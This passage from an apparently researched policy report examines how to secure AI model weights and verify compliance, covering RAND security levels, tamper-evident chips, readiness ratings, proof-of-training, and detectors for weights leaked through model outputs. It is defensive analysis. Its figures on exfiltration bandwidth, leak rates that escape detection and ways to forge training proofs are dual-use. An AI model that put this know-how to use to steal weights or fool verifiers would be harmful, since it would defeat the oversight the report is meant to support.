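A tamper-proof device prevents interference, while a tamper-evident one may not prevent it but keeps traces that someone can find later. Ansari argues that governments should ask for tamper evidence when the adversary is a state, following the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. Engineers would then only have to ensure that an attack leaves marks the attacker could not reliably remove.

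The argument is strongest when evasion requires many chips, because inspectors can then rely on samples. If an owner has altered 100 of 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the owner has altered only one, the chance falls to 3%. Tamper evidence is therefore better suited to catching a large hidden training run than to catching the theft of a single key.

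Inspectors also need access to the chips. They cannot examine a smuggled chip, although a registry might show that it is missing. Remote checks cannot replace a visit if a compromised machine can still pass them, as in TEE.fail. The flexHEG design would partly address this by erasing the chip's signing key when its enclosure detects interference. The chip could then no longer give valid answers, which would alert a remote inspector, but the inspector would still have to visit to tell an attack from a fault.

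Detection then has to lead to a response. The deterrence condition multiplies the chance of detection by the penalty, so even a 95% chance of detection has no deterrent effect if the penalty is zero. Ansari acknowledges that the IAEA works with the consent of its member states and cannot enforce its findings alone. States relying on tamper-evident chips would have to agree beforehand on how to respond to a broken seal, such as by ending chip sales, and be willing to respond that way even to a powerful country.

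The response may also come too late. If inspectors visit once a year, a state could complete a three-month training run and use the model before anyone examined the chips. A fine or a sales ban might deter the state from trying, but neither would undo the training or retrieve stolen weights. If one successful attack would cause irreversible harm, researchers have to make prevention the standard and accept that the mechanism may be infeasible against states for now.

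Weaknesses inserted during manufacture, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states, could defeat both standards. A chip that left the factory with a hidden flaw has no broken seal, and an entire production run may have the same flaw. Petrie and colleagues propose that the parties secure and monitor the supply chain until all of them trust the result. To do this, rivals would have to admit each other's inspectors to chip factories as well as data centers.

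## Assessing whether model weights can be secured

A company protecting its model weights can decide who gets near the machines, unlike a regulator trying to control chips in someone else's building. But weights are valuable only in use, so staff experiment on them and customers send requests to the model over the internet. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study discussed earlier, examines what a company would have to do to keep different attackers from stealing its weights while still using them.

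RAND's initial study considered only theft of the weights. A model's architecture, the plan of its internal structure, is harder to protect because an engineer could memorize it. A company that could secure its weights might therefore still be unable to protect its other secrets. RAND later applied the same framework to the techniques behind AI models in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), and noted that people can reveal some of them in a brief conversation.

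### Attackers and methods of attack

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 18 who worked or had worked at frontier AI companies and six information security specialists in government. They sorted attackers into five categories of operational capacity (OC) and defined a security level (SL) to match each.

| Attackers | People | Time | Budget, up to | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
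| OC1: amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The figures for OC3 describe an outside group. An insider has much less money but already has access.

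The researchers then listed 38 methods of attack, ranging from deceiving employees to armed break-ins. With the experts' help, they estimated how likely each category of attacker was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 (at most 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). OC5 attackers scored 5 on 20 of the methods, OC4 attackers on nine and OC3 attackers on two.

RAND based these scores on an average technology company with SL1 defenses and counted any attack that brings the attacker closer to the weights as a success, so they don't measure the chance of stealing weights from a well-defended company. RAND used the scores to assign each defense to a security level. For example, an armed break-in scored 1 for OC3 and 2 for OC4, so under RAND's rule the defenses against it start at SL4.

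Some of the study's counts are inconsistent. The methods chapter lists 32 interviewees, but the conclusion gives 31. The attack methods do add up to 38, but the number feasible only for states is "about a dozen" in the summary and eight in a later chapter. Applying that chapter's rule to the table of scores gives nine, or eight without military takeover, which is feasible only for OC5. The differences do not affect the verdict, but "a dozen" overstates how many new kinds of attack a company must consider when it moves beyond SL3.

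RAND also warns against judging a defense by the market price of an attack. A state that has already developed a tool can reuse it at little extra cost. C in the deterrence condition above may therefore be much lower for a state than for a criminal who has to buy the same tool.

### What changes from SL3 to SL5

RAND gives a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it estimates to be the minimum. The table gives examples from the top three levels. The last column draws on both RAND and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group trying to make SL5 achievable.

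| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | At most 20 can copy the weights | Occasional integrity tests of staff | Supervision of everyone near the machines | Exists, but private vetting may not stop states |
| Isolation | Few storage sites, dedicated machines | Hardware limits on outgoing data | Complete isolation, except for models in public use | Exists for internal use; needs development for public use |
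| Confidential computing | Not required | Required when available | Formal verification of key hardware | Being built, with gaps in current chips |
| Hardware supply chain | Security considered when buying | Audit of all hardware | Made in-house or by an extremely reliable source | Guidance exists; needs research |
| Physical security | Two locked doors or checkpoints on every route in | More guards, no personal devices nearby | Protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence | Exists, but needs adapting to AI data centers |
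| Independent layers of defense | 2 | 4 | 8 | Depends on the rows above |

Companies could restrict access to weights with existing tools, but experts disagreed about how much restriction is needed. Some thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers use the weights without reading them would reduce this conflict. Spies hired as employees are a harder problem. RAND estimated that the most capable states have a better than 80% chance of placing a candidate in an average technology company, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any company can vet staff well enough without government help.

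Networks with no outside connection are also an established technology, though RAND estimated a 60 to 80% chance that an OC5 attacker could reach into one. The Task Force's draft therefore adds a second barrier by putting the weights in "weight enclaves", separate areas inside the isolated network where only tested and signed code may run. Researchers and AI systems can try out new code elsewhere on the network.

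Confidential computing keeps weights encrypted except inside a trusted execution environment. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the accompanying processor to protect their memory. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the need to trust that processor.

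The supply chain requirement may be the hardest for a company to meet alone. A company that buys its AI chips would have to show that the chip maker and all of its suppliers were extremely reliable. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists hardware supply chains among the neglected areas where governments should fund research, along with information leaks from chips through side channels such as power use.

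To secure buildings, the Task Force can draw on the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. These rules cover walls, alarms and shielding against stray electromagnetic signals. The methods are well established but hard to add to a finished data center.

### Time, state help and progress since 2024

In 2024, RAND gave five years as an example of how long reaching SL5 might take, which would mean 2029. RAND also thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to complete the necessary measures. Nevo has since proposed a national program to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Thiergart and colleagues suggest more specific help with vetting, including classified contracts, shared intelligence and new legal powers.

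The Task Force began work in March 2025. Its participants include AI company leaders, chip suppliers and data center operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart hoped to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. The 2026 draft sets a target of 2028 or 2029 and adds that a company should be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. These dates are close to RAND's estimate, but they are goals, so they do not independently confirm it.

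The Task Force's draft also widens the requirement, so a company could meet RAND's SL5 benchmark and fail the Task Force's. RAND's SL5 concerns theft and leaves out measures that need novel research. The draft also covers sabotage, so it requires companies to screen incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening is not enough against sophisticated attackers and that only research breakthroughs would fully solve the problem.

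AI companies' own safety frameworks are less specific. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023 that link a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. RAND found in 2024 that such frameworks often named the attackers a model should withstand, but did not yet have concrete plans for security measures. Senior security staff from both companies contributed to the Task Force's draft. Their involvement shows that they take SL5 seriously but does not commit either company to building it.

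### Limiting outgoing bandwidth

If hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, an attacker cannot copy the weights out faster than that limit, even after taking over a server.

Suppose that the weights fill 1 terabyte (TB), or 10^12 bytes. RAND suggests, as an example, that researchers could work through a connection that releases 400 kilobytes (KB) per hour. Copying the whole file would take

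10^12 ÷ (4 × 10^5) = 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years.

A thief might not need the whole file. Models often still work well with only 4 bits per weight, so if the original used 16, the thief could copy a quarter of the data. In some designs, a quarter of the weights might also be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, which would reduce the total to about 62 gigabytes (GB). RAND advises companies to assume the useful part is at most a tenth of the full file. Stealing 100 GB would still take about 29 years.

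A public service needs far more bandwidth. If 100,000 users are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens per second and 4 bytes per token, the service must send 20 megabytes (MB) per second.

| | Limit of 400 KB per hour | Limit of 20 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Time to copy 1 TB | 285 years | 14 hours |
| Time to copy 100 GB | 29 years | 83 minutes |
| Users served at once | Fewer than one | 100,000 |

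The lower limit allows about 28 tokens per second in total, roughly half of what a single user needs. The higher limit supports the service but no longer prevents theft. A thief who used all of it would interrupt the service and attract attention, but one who used only 1% could copy the full terabyte in 58 days, or 100 GB in six. For a public service, the company must therefore also control what data leaves, for example by allowing out only the text that the model generates.

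Even for internal research, the security that output limits provide depends on how they are set. RAND suggests that each researcher might receive 1 GB of output per month, with perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need about eight years to take 100 GB, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. RAND also suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, that would leave each of the 50 researchers less than 17 MB per month, which could seriously hamper their work.

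This arithmetic may explain why RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The supporters' case is strong for a small research team, and the critics' case is strong for a popular public service.

The Task Force's draft adopts a physical limit on data transfers for its weight enclaves and requires staff to carry anything larger on encrypted storage devices. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, a problem that Thiergart and colleagues list among their main open questions.

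### Whether anyone can verify a level

A company could install every measure on the SL4 list and still lose its weights to an OC4 attacker, because the level is defined by the attackers it stops and the benchmark lists measures that experts expect to stop them. That expectation has broad support for the lower levels, but for SL4 and SL5, experts' views ranged from the claim that SL3 measures would stop everyone to the claim that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The public record of past attacks cannot resolve this disagreement, since several national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

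A system could also meet these definitions and still be breached. RAND expects an SL4 system to stop "most" standard operations, and the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 of these per year. If a company had a 90% chance of stopping each of ten independent attacks, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 65%. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, since RAND asks only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system would stop most top-priority operations.

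RAND intends the benchmarks to help security teams find gaps, not to serve as a standard or compliance regime. They can do this without predicting the outcome of an attack. If auditors find an unmonitored copy of the weights on a researcher's server, they can reject a claim of SL3 without staging a theft. Confirming a claim is much harder, particularly at SL5. A hired team with $1 million can imitate an OC3 group, but nobody is likely to spend $1 billion and several years imitating an OC5 operation.

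Who checks the security also matters. RAND's benchmarks call for outside reviews from SL2 upward and for an elite external team from SL3. In the Task Force's draft, however, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits an SL5 facility. A regulator would have reason to want someone independent. So would the parties to a treaty, since a stolen model could run outside the data centers they monitor.

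Independent inspectors would need an agreed standard. IAPS proposes one that starts with current best practice and later adds levels for state attackers, so that governments could refer to it in procurement and export rules. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the US standards agency, NIST, has drafted an analysis of threats and gaps in AI data center security, with basic recommendations. On the lower levels of its framework for algorithmic secrets, RAND (2026) says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" similar measures.

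### Whether SL5 allows commercial use

A company that reached SL5 might be unable to sell access to the protected model. RAND exempts models in public use from complete isolation, but says that companies need more research and development before they can run such models at SL5. It recommends building a device that would answer requests without releasing the weights, much as a hardware security module uses a secret key without releasing it. SL5 would also make a service less reliable, because engineers could not connect outside equipment to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault.

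Thiergart and colleagues reply that SL5 is mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to get a growing share of a model's value from internal research rather than from customers. It could then keep its strongest model isolated and sell access to a weaker one.

This is a reasonable plan, but it changes the claim being assessed. SL5 could be feasible around 2028 or 2029 for a model that never leaves an isolated network, if chip makers close the remaining gaps and governments help with vetting. Reaching SL5 for a model that answers the public also depends on the special hardware RAND recommended. The plan would fail commercially if customers insisted on the strongest model or a competitor with weaker security offered one.

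## Rating readiness on a scale

RAND's list of SL5 measures mixes products already on sale with devices that nobody has built. Technology readiness levels (TRLs) rate a technology's maturity from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system in operation. A NASA researcher devised the first scale, with seven levels, in 1974, but the levels had no formal definitions until 1989. The US Department of Defense adopted readiness assessments in the 1990s. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* on how federal agencies should carry them out.

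The table paraphrases the nine levels from the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*. The last column shows how Ansari grouped them into four tiers in the April 2026 study of hardware mechanisms.

| Level | What developers have shown | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Speculative |
| 2 | A concept or application | Requires R&D |
| 3 | A critical function or proof of concept | Requires R&D |
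| 4 | A component that works in the laboratory | Near-term |
| 5 | Validation at laboratory scale | Near-term |
| 6 | A pilot-scale prototype that works in a relevant environment | Near-term |
| 7 | A full-scale prototype that works in a relevant environment | Currently deployable |
| 8 | A complete system that passes its tests | Currently deployable |
| 9 | A system in operation | Currently deployable |

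A mechanism at level 7 could count as "currently deployable," the top tier, well before anyone could install it. GAO expects a technology to reach at least level 6, and preferably level 7, before product development begins, and production comes after that.

### How assessors assign a level

GAO asks assessors to break a system into parts and identify its critical technologies. A technology is critical if it is new or used in a new way, and the system needs it to meet its requirements within cost and schedule. Even a familiar technology can qualify, for example if it will operate in an environment it was not designed for. GAO warns that assessors can wrongly leave out technologies they have known for a long time.

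The assessors then agree with the program's managers on what evidence would establish each level, and examine test data, designs and reports. GAO wants an independent team to interview the testers and check whether they tested the right article under the right conditions.

The conditions matter because a technology that is mature in one environment may be less mature in another. GAO defines the relevant environment by the aspects of real use that put the technology's operation at risk. These might be radiation and cold for a space telescope, but the main risk to a chip that reports on its owner comes from the owner. By this standard, a prototype that has worked only with a cooperative owner has not reached level 6 as a mechanism for governing uncooperative ones.

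### Twenty hardware mechanisms in four tiers

Ansari found that eight of the 20 hardware mechanisms have a version in the top tier:

- cloud providers' billing records
- software that recognizes AI training from a data center's activity
- power monitoring
- analysis of trade data
- physical inspection
- cloud providers' power to refuse customers
- export controls
- reporting rules for large training runs

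The near-term tier includes identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries and software that locates chips. On-chip meters, hardware off-switches and methods for proving how a developer trained a model require R&D. The speculative tier includes a cryptographic lock that would prevent a training run from starting until several parties had signed.

Some mechanisms appear in more than one tier. For example, software has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Ansari therefore rates it deployable where customers cooperate and near-term where they do not. Because of such splits, the summary table has 26 entries for 20 mechanisms. Some ratings in the table also differ from those in the text, such as the rating for controls on chipmaking equipment, which is deployable in the text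 but only near-term in the table.

None of the eight deployable mechanisms is a function built into a chip. Export controls and reporting rules are laws, and inspections mainly need staff and authority. Counting these eight makes 40% of the "hardware-level" mechanisms deployable. A government choosing among all its options has reason to want laws and inspections on the list, but the percentage depends on what the author includes. Adding five more existing laws would raise it to 52% (13 of 25) without any engineering progress.

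Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of treaty verification. Four require R&D: on-chip metering, proof of training, off-switches and the checking processor in the flexHEG design. The other two, inspections and supply chain controls, are far more mature. Ansari concludes that treaties most need the least mature mechanisms. That conclusion is therefore sound for a treaty that limits what chips compute, but weaker for one that bans new chip factories, because inspectors could check compliance with the ban without any of the four.

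### The evidence behind the ratings

The April ratings are one author's assessment of literature published from 2022 to 2026. Ansari rated each mechanism by its most advanced publicly documented state and, where sources disagreed, chose the more conservative rating. Each rating therefore reflects the best published result unless another source disputes it. Such a dispute is unlikely when only one group has studied a mechanism in detail, as with chip location.

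Ansari acknowledges that the ratings did not come from a formal survey of experts or an independent readiness review. Chip makers and intelligence agencies may also have more advanced work that is unpublished.

For the September 2026 study of inference-time mechanisms, which govern the use of finished models, Ansari added a second rater, an engineer with no previous involvement. The engineer rated seven of the 20 mechanisms without seeing Ansari's ratings. They agreed on five, and the engineer rated the other two one tier less ready than Ansari had.

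The raw agreement was 5 out of 7, or 0.714. Given how often each rater used each tier, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 0.388. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

(0.714 − 0.388) ÷ (1 − 0.388) = 0.53

Ansari's main figure is higher, at 0.74, because it uses a version of kappa that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Ansari chose this version in advance. The paper reports both figures and warns that changing a single rating would move the higher one by about 0.13. The direction of the disagreements may matter more. The second rater downgraded two of the five sampled mechanisms that Ansari considered deployable. At that rate, the study's 15 deployable mechanisms would fall to nine, although five mechanisms are too few for a reliable estimate.

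The second rater also worked from a brief that described each mechanism and its commercial and academic background. The check could therefore show whether two people apply the scale the same way to the same brief, but not whether the brief left out evidence. A stronger test would use several raters who each collected evidence separately. The April study had no second rater.

### Readiness against capable adversaries

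The September study rates readiness and protection separately. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. Ansari rates each mechanism's protection against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, the organization that runs it, a user, and someone who retrains it.

Of the 20 mechanisms, 13 are adequate against a user with low capability, six against a user with medium capability and three against a user with high capability. Against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, three offer partial protection and 17 are inadequate.

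Output filtering is in the top readiness tier because all four providers in the study already filter what their models produce. But Ansari rates it adequate against only two of the 12 adversaries, a low-capability user and a low-capability operator. A more capable operator can switch the filter off, and someone who retrains the model can teach it to avoid triggering the filter. Ansari therefore applies the readiness rating only to the adversaries the filter was meant to stop.

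The protection ratings can also be too generous. Ansari rates published evaluation results as adequate against anyone who retrains a model, reasoning that new tests would reveal the change, but then marks this rating for reconsideration because an adversary could skip the tests or submit a different model. Providers can already publish their own results, but results that outsiders could verify cryptographically still require R&D.

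The top tier of the scale changed between April and September, although Ansari calls the two scales identical. In April it required a working prototype or production system for the mechanism, while in September the underlying technology only had to be in commercial use. The rise from eight deployable mechanisms in April to 15 in September therefore does not show that controls on the use of models are almost twice as ready as controls on hardware.

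### Operation counters rated twice

Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that record quantities such as FLOP, memory accesses and power use. The counters are meant for debugging, and for that purpose they are at level 9 because the H100 is a commercial product in everyday use.

A regulator would need a more demanding system, one that reports the true total FLOP of a training run even if the chips' owner wants a lower figure. Ansari notes that the existing counters are accessible through firmware and were not designed to resist tampering. Under GAO's test, this new use makes the counter a critical technology again, even though it is familiar. The system would also need parts other than the counter.

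| Part | Available today | Needed against the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | Records operations for debugging | A count the owner cannot alter or reset |
| Signed report | The H100 can sign statements about its firmware | A signature that covers the count, with a key that survives physical attack |
| Cluster total | Each chip has its own counters | A total for thousands of chips, with none left out or counted twice |
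| Enclosure | Published designs | A manufactured enclosure that has withstood attacks |

Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", which corresponds to levels 2 and 3, because no working prototype of the whole system exists. The counter is the same circuit in both cases, but the rating falls from 9 to at most 3, partly because the owner is hostile and partly because the connections between the counter and the rest of the system are untested.

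A middle case is Ansari's suggestion to use the existing counters for domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate, which would need much less new engineering. Under September's definition, on-chip metering could arguably move into the top tier immediately, because the counters are already in commercial use. The readiness level of "on-chip metering" therefore depends on which system is meant and whether its owner cooperates.

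### What the levels leave out

Readiness levels are ordinal, so they rank technologies without measuring the distance between them. Moving from level 2 to level 3 might take a few months in a laboratory, while moving from 6 to 7 might require a new generation of chips. Averaging levels is therefore meaningless. Suppose a metering system has a counter at level 9, signed reports at level 8 and an enclosure at level 2. The average of 6.3 suggests the system could be ready soon, but nobody could rely on it until the enclosure worked. The weighted kappa of 0.74 has a similar weakness, because its formula treats the four tiers as evenly spaced.

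Using the lowest level instead of the average would avoid this mistake but still not show whether the parts work together. GAO notes that readiness assessments focus on individual technologies. In the TEE.fail attack, for example, the AI chip and the processor next to it were both mature commercial products, but the researchers exploited how one relied on the other.

A readiness level is also a poor guide to how long the remaining work will take. GAO states that an assessment does not measure a program's ability to meet its cost or schedule goals. Of two mechanisms at level 3, one might need only new firmware, while the other might have to wait until new chips replace the old ones. In September, Ansari gave rough times for the middle tiers, two to three years for "near-term" and five to ten for "requires R&D". These estimates are separate from the ratings and need their own evidence.

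Security mechanisms also raise a problem that NASA did not have, because attackers, unlike radiation, study the defenses they face and publish what they find. The 2025 attacks on trusted execution environments made some attestation less reliable without any change to the processors. A security mechanism's readiness level can therefore fall, so assessors need to date it and review it after each important attack.

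Engineers have proposed other scales to fill some of these gaps. Integration readiness levels rate the connections between technologies, system readiness levels rate the whole system, and a ten-level manufacturing scale rates a producer's readiness to make the product. According to GAO, the US Department of Energy also assesses complete waste-processing systems. A comparable assessment of on-chip metering would test a whole cluster and its reporting software while a hired team tried to falsify the reported total.

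These scales still require judgment. If assessors multiply or average component levels to get a system score, they again treat ordinal levels as quantities. Some agencies use calculators that turn answers to standard questions into a level. According to GAO, some experts value these calculators because they make ratings repeatable, while others fear that assessors will tick boxes instead of examining the evidence critically.

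GAO also recommends a maturation plan for each immature technology. A useful plan for on-chip metering would specify the next prototype, the attacks it must withstand, and the time and money needed to build and test it.

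## Judging what a prototype proves

A readiness rating often depends on a single prototype. A successful demonstration shows that a technique can work once, usually with everyone involved cooperating. A regulator needs to know whether it will keep working at thousands of sites, including some whose operators want it to fail. These questions help assess how much evidence a demonstration provides for that.

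| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which function ran? | Recording a chip's activity is easier than proving that the record is complete |
| On what hardware? | A different chip or software version can change the results |
| At what scale? | Errors that are rare on a few chips are common on 100,000 |
| With whose cooperation? | A hostile operator may withhold or forge the logs that a helpful one supplies |
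| Against which attacks? | A defense that stops known attacks may fail against new ones |
| With what error rates? | Someone has to investigate every false alarm, and missed violations go unpunished |
| With what overhead? | Operators may refuse a check that slows their work |

For example, press reports describe what Nvidia's location software does, but not how it performs when a chip's owner tries to fool it.

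### Proof of training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way for a developer to prove that it had trained a model, without the verifier repeating the whole training run. They had ownership disputes and outsourced training in mind, but researchers later adapted the idea to governance. It works as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights. Each saved copy is a checkpoint. The developer also records the settings and the data used between checkpoints.
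2. The developer signs the record, which includes hashes of the data so that nobody can swap the data later.
3. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random or come with a proof of their own.
4. The verifier picks some segments of the run, chiefly those in which the weights changed most, and repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next.
5. If the result is close enough to the developer's next checkpoint, the segment passes.

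The verifier cannot demand an exact match, because small rounding differences in the hardware accumulate during training. The tolerance has to be larger than the biggest error in an honest replay but smaller than the distance between two models trained independently. For a small image classifier, replaying a single training step gave an error of about 0.001 of that distance. Replaying the entire run gave an error above 0.9 of it on most measures, so an honest copy looked almost as different as an unrelated model, and the verifier has to replay short segments instead.

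Jia and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, each trained on 50,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and showed that an honest developer could pass. Their claim that forging a proof would take at least as much work as training rested on a theoretical analysis and on the kinds of forgery they had thought of. Later researchers refuted that claim, including in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). The replay results for honest developers still stand, but they are little use to a regulator who suspects the developer.

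*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses a harder problem, in which a dishonest developer wants to hide which data it used and may spend more on the forgery than on the original training. The paper adds two defenses. The first calculates the order of the training data from a hash of the data, so the developer cannot choose a convenient order. The second uses the fact that a model does unusually well on data it has just seen. If a checkpoint lacks this effect for the data the developer declared, the verifier replays that segment.

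The new tests added only 1.3% to the compute used for training, not counting any replays. They caught every published attack on proof-of-learning that the researchers considered practical at scale. But the researchers carried out the attacks themselves, and they acknowledged that a developer could still add small amounts of undeclared data or combine attacks in new ways. They called their methods an "opening proposal" and did not claim to have proved them secure.

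The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with four GPUs. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, that is

6 × (1.24 × 10^8) × (8.8 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP,

or about 1.5 million times less than the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The memorization effect grew stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but it appeared weaker near the end of training.

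A larger experiment would not remove every limit. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, which frontier developers now rely on, because the data does not exist before training begins. The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's data, weights and code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed the detection of data and code designed to fool partial replays as an open problem. The experiments therefore support the claim that checking a cooperative developer can take few resources, but they do not show that the method would catch a developer determined to cheat.

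### Checking inference by recomputation

A verifier can also check the use of a finished model by running the same request again on a trusted machine. Even if the operator is honest, the two runs may give different answers, because computers round numbers and so the result can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. On an AI chip, the order can change with the number of other requests the server is handling.

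*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one request produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely token. The paper's method, Token-DiFR, handles this variation by having the provider and the verifier share a seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched. Where tokens differ, Token-DiFR measures how far the provider's token scored below the one the verifier would have chosen, a gap that is usually very small when the provider is honest.

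To set the tolerance, the verifier collects scores from trusted runs and picks a threshold that few of them exceed. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their method at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Within 300 tokens, it scored above 0.999 at detecting a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, which saves the provider money. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. The method adds no work for the provider, and the verifier can process a finished answer several times faster than the provider generated it.

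The tests covered three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. When the provider and verifier used different hardware, the method could not reliably detect the two smallest deviations in the largest model. One honest software setup also differed from the reference about as much as a real deviation did, so the researchers left it out of their main results for that model. This was reasonable, but it shows that the false-alarm rate depends on which setups the verifier accepts as honest. *VeriLLM* (2025) reports that simple tests can separate normal from compressed models even between an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090, but its results cover only one model, with 7 billion weights.

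Some checks prove less than their names suggest. Karvonen and colleagues tested compact records of a model's internal values and found that they revealed 4-bit compression within two tokens. The records show that the model could have processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. Cryptographic proofs have a similar limit. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that a proof of a replay in a standard form is not evidence that the original run took place.

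### Detecting hidden leaks

Recomputation can also help a company notice if someone has taken over a server and is hiding pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) estimated that their detector would slow such a theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The estimate assumes that the logs and the verifying server are trustworthy. A company defending itself may be able to ensure this, but a regulator who suspects the company would need someone other than the company to control both.

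The paper gives the false-alarm rate as under 10^-2 in one place and as 10^-2 percent in another. If a verifier checked all 5 million tokens per second from the service in the earlier bandwidth example, there would be up to 50,000 false alarms per second at the higher rate and 500 at the lower.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the detector with a simple rule that raised an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. At least 98% of honest sequences of 250 responses triggered a false alarm. This shows that a low error rate per token may not give a security team a usable alarm. It does not refute Rinberg and colleagues, who had left open how to combine results across tokens.

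The newer detector combines evidence across responses. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, as long as the prompts, model and software resemble those used to calibrate it. No honest sequence triggered it, and it caught every sequence from an attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses. The table shows how often it caught a better-informed attacker within 250 responses.

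| Model | Honest tokens that differ | Honest responses with a difference | Caught at lowest leak rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The attack was hardest to detect in the two models with the most honest variation. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the highest leak rate was about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, an attacker who controlled every answer from the 100,000-user service would need about 20 months to leak 1 TB, but only about 8,400 tokens to leak a 256-bit secret key. The detector may therefore protect a large file of weights well enough but not the keys that other mechanisms depend on. A longer test might have caught more of these attacks.

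The three papers on Token-DiFR and leaks build on one another, but they share an author, Keri Warr of Anthropic, and came out of the same research program, so their results are not independent confirmation of each other.

### From 8 chips to 100,000

Suppose a check wrongly flags a compliant chip 0.1% of the time. A test bench with 8 chips would have about one false alarm every 125 rounds of checks, so a short demonstration would probably produce none. With 100,000 chips, there would be about 100 false alarms in every round.

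Real violations could be hard to find among false alarms. If a check catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of compliant chips, it could be applied to 100,000 chips, 10 of which are used in violation of the rules. Inspectors would then receive 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of the alarms would be correct.

Inspectors could repeat the check and act only if a chip fails twice. If the errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms to one in every ten rounds, while detection would fall from 90% to 81%. But the errors may have a lasting cause, such as an unusual software version, and then the same honest chips would fail every time.

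A small test also cannot establish that the false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1%. To support that figure with 95% confidence, researchers need about 3,000 independent checks of honest chips without a false alarm. Eight chips would each have to pass 375 rounds, and even then the result would apply only to the hardware and software in the test.

### Enclosures and add-on hardware

A false alarm can make a tamper-protected enclosure unusable. According to Ansari, the flexHEG enclosure might erase its secrets by permanently blowing fuses. If vibration or routine maintenance set off 0.1% of 100,000 enclosures each year, operators would lose the use of about 100 annually. A demonstration therefore has to show that the enclosure both reacts to an attack and survives years of normal use.

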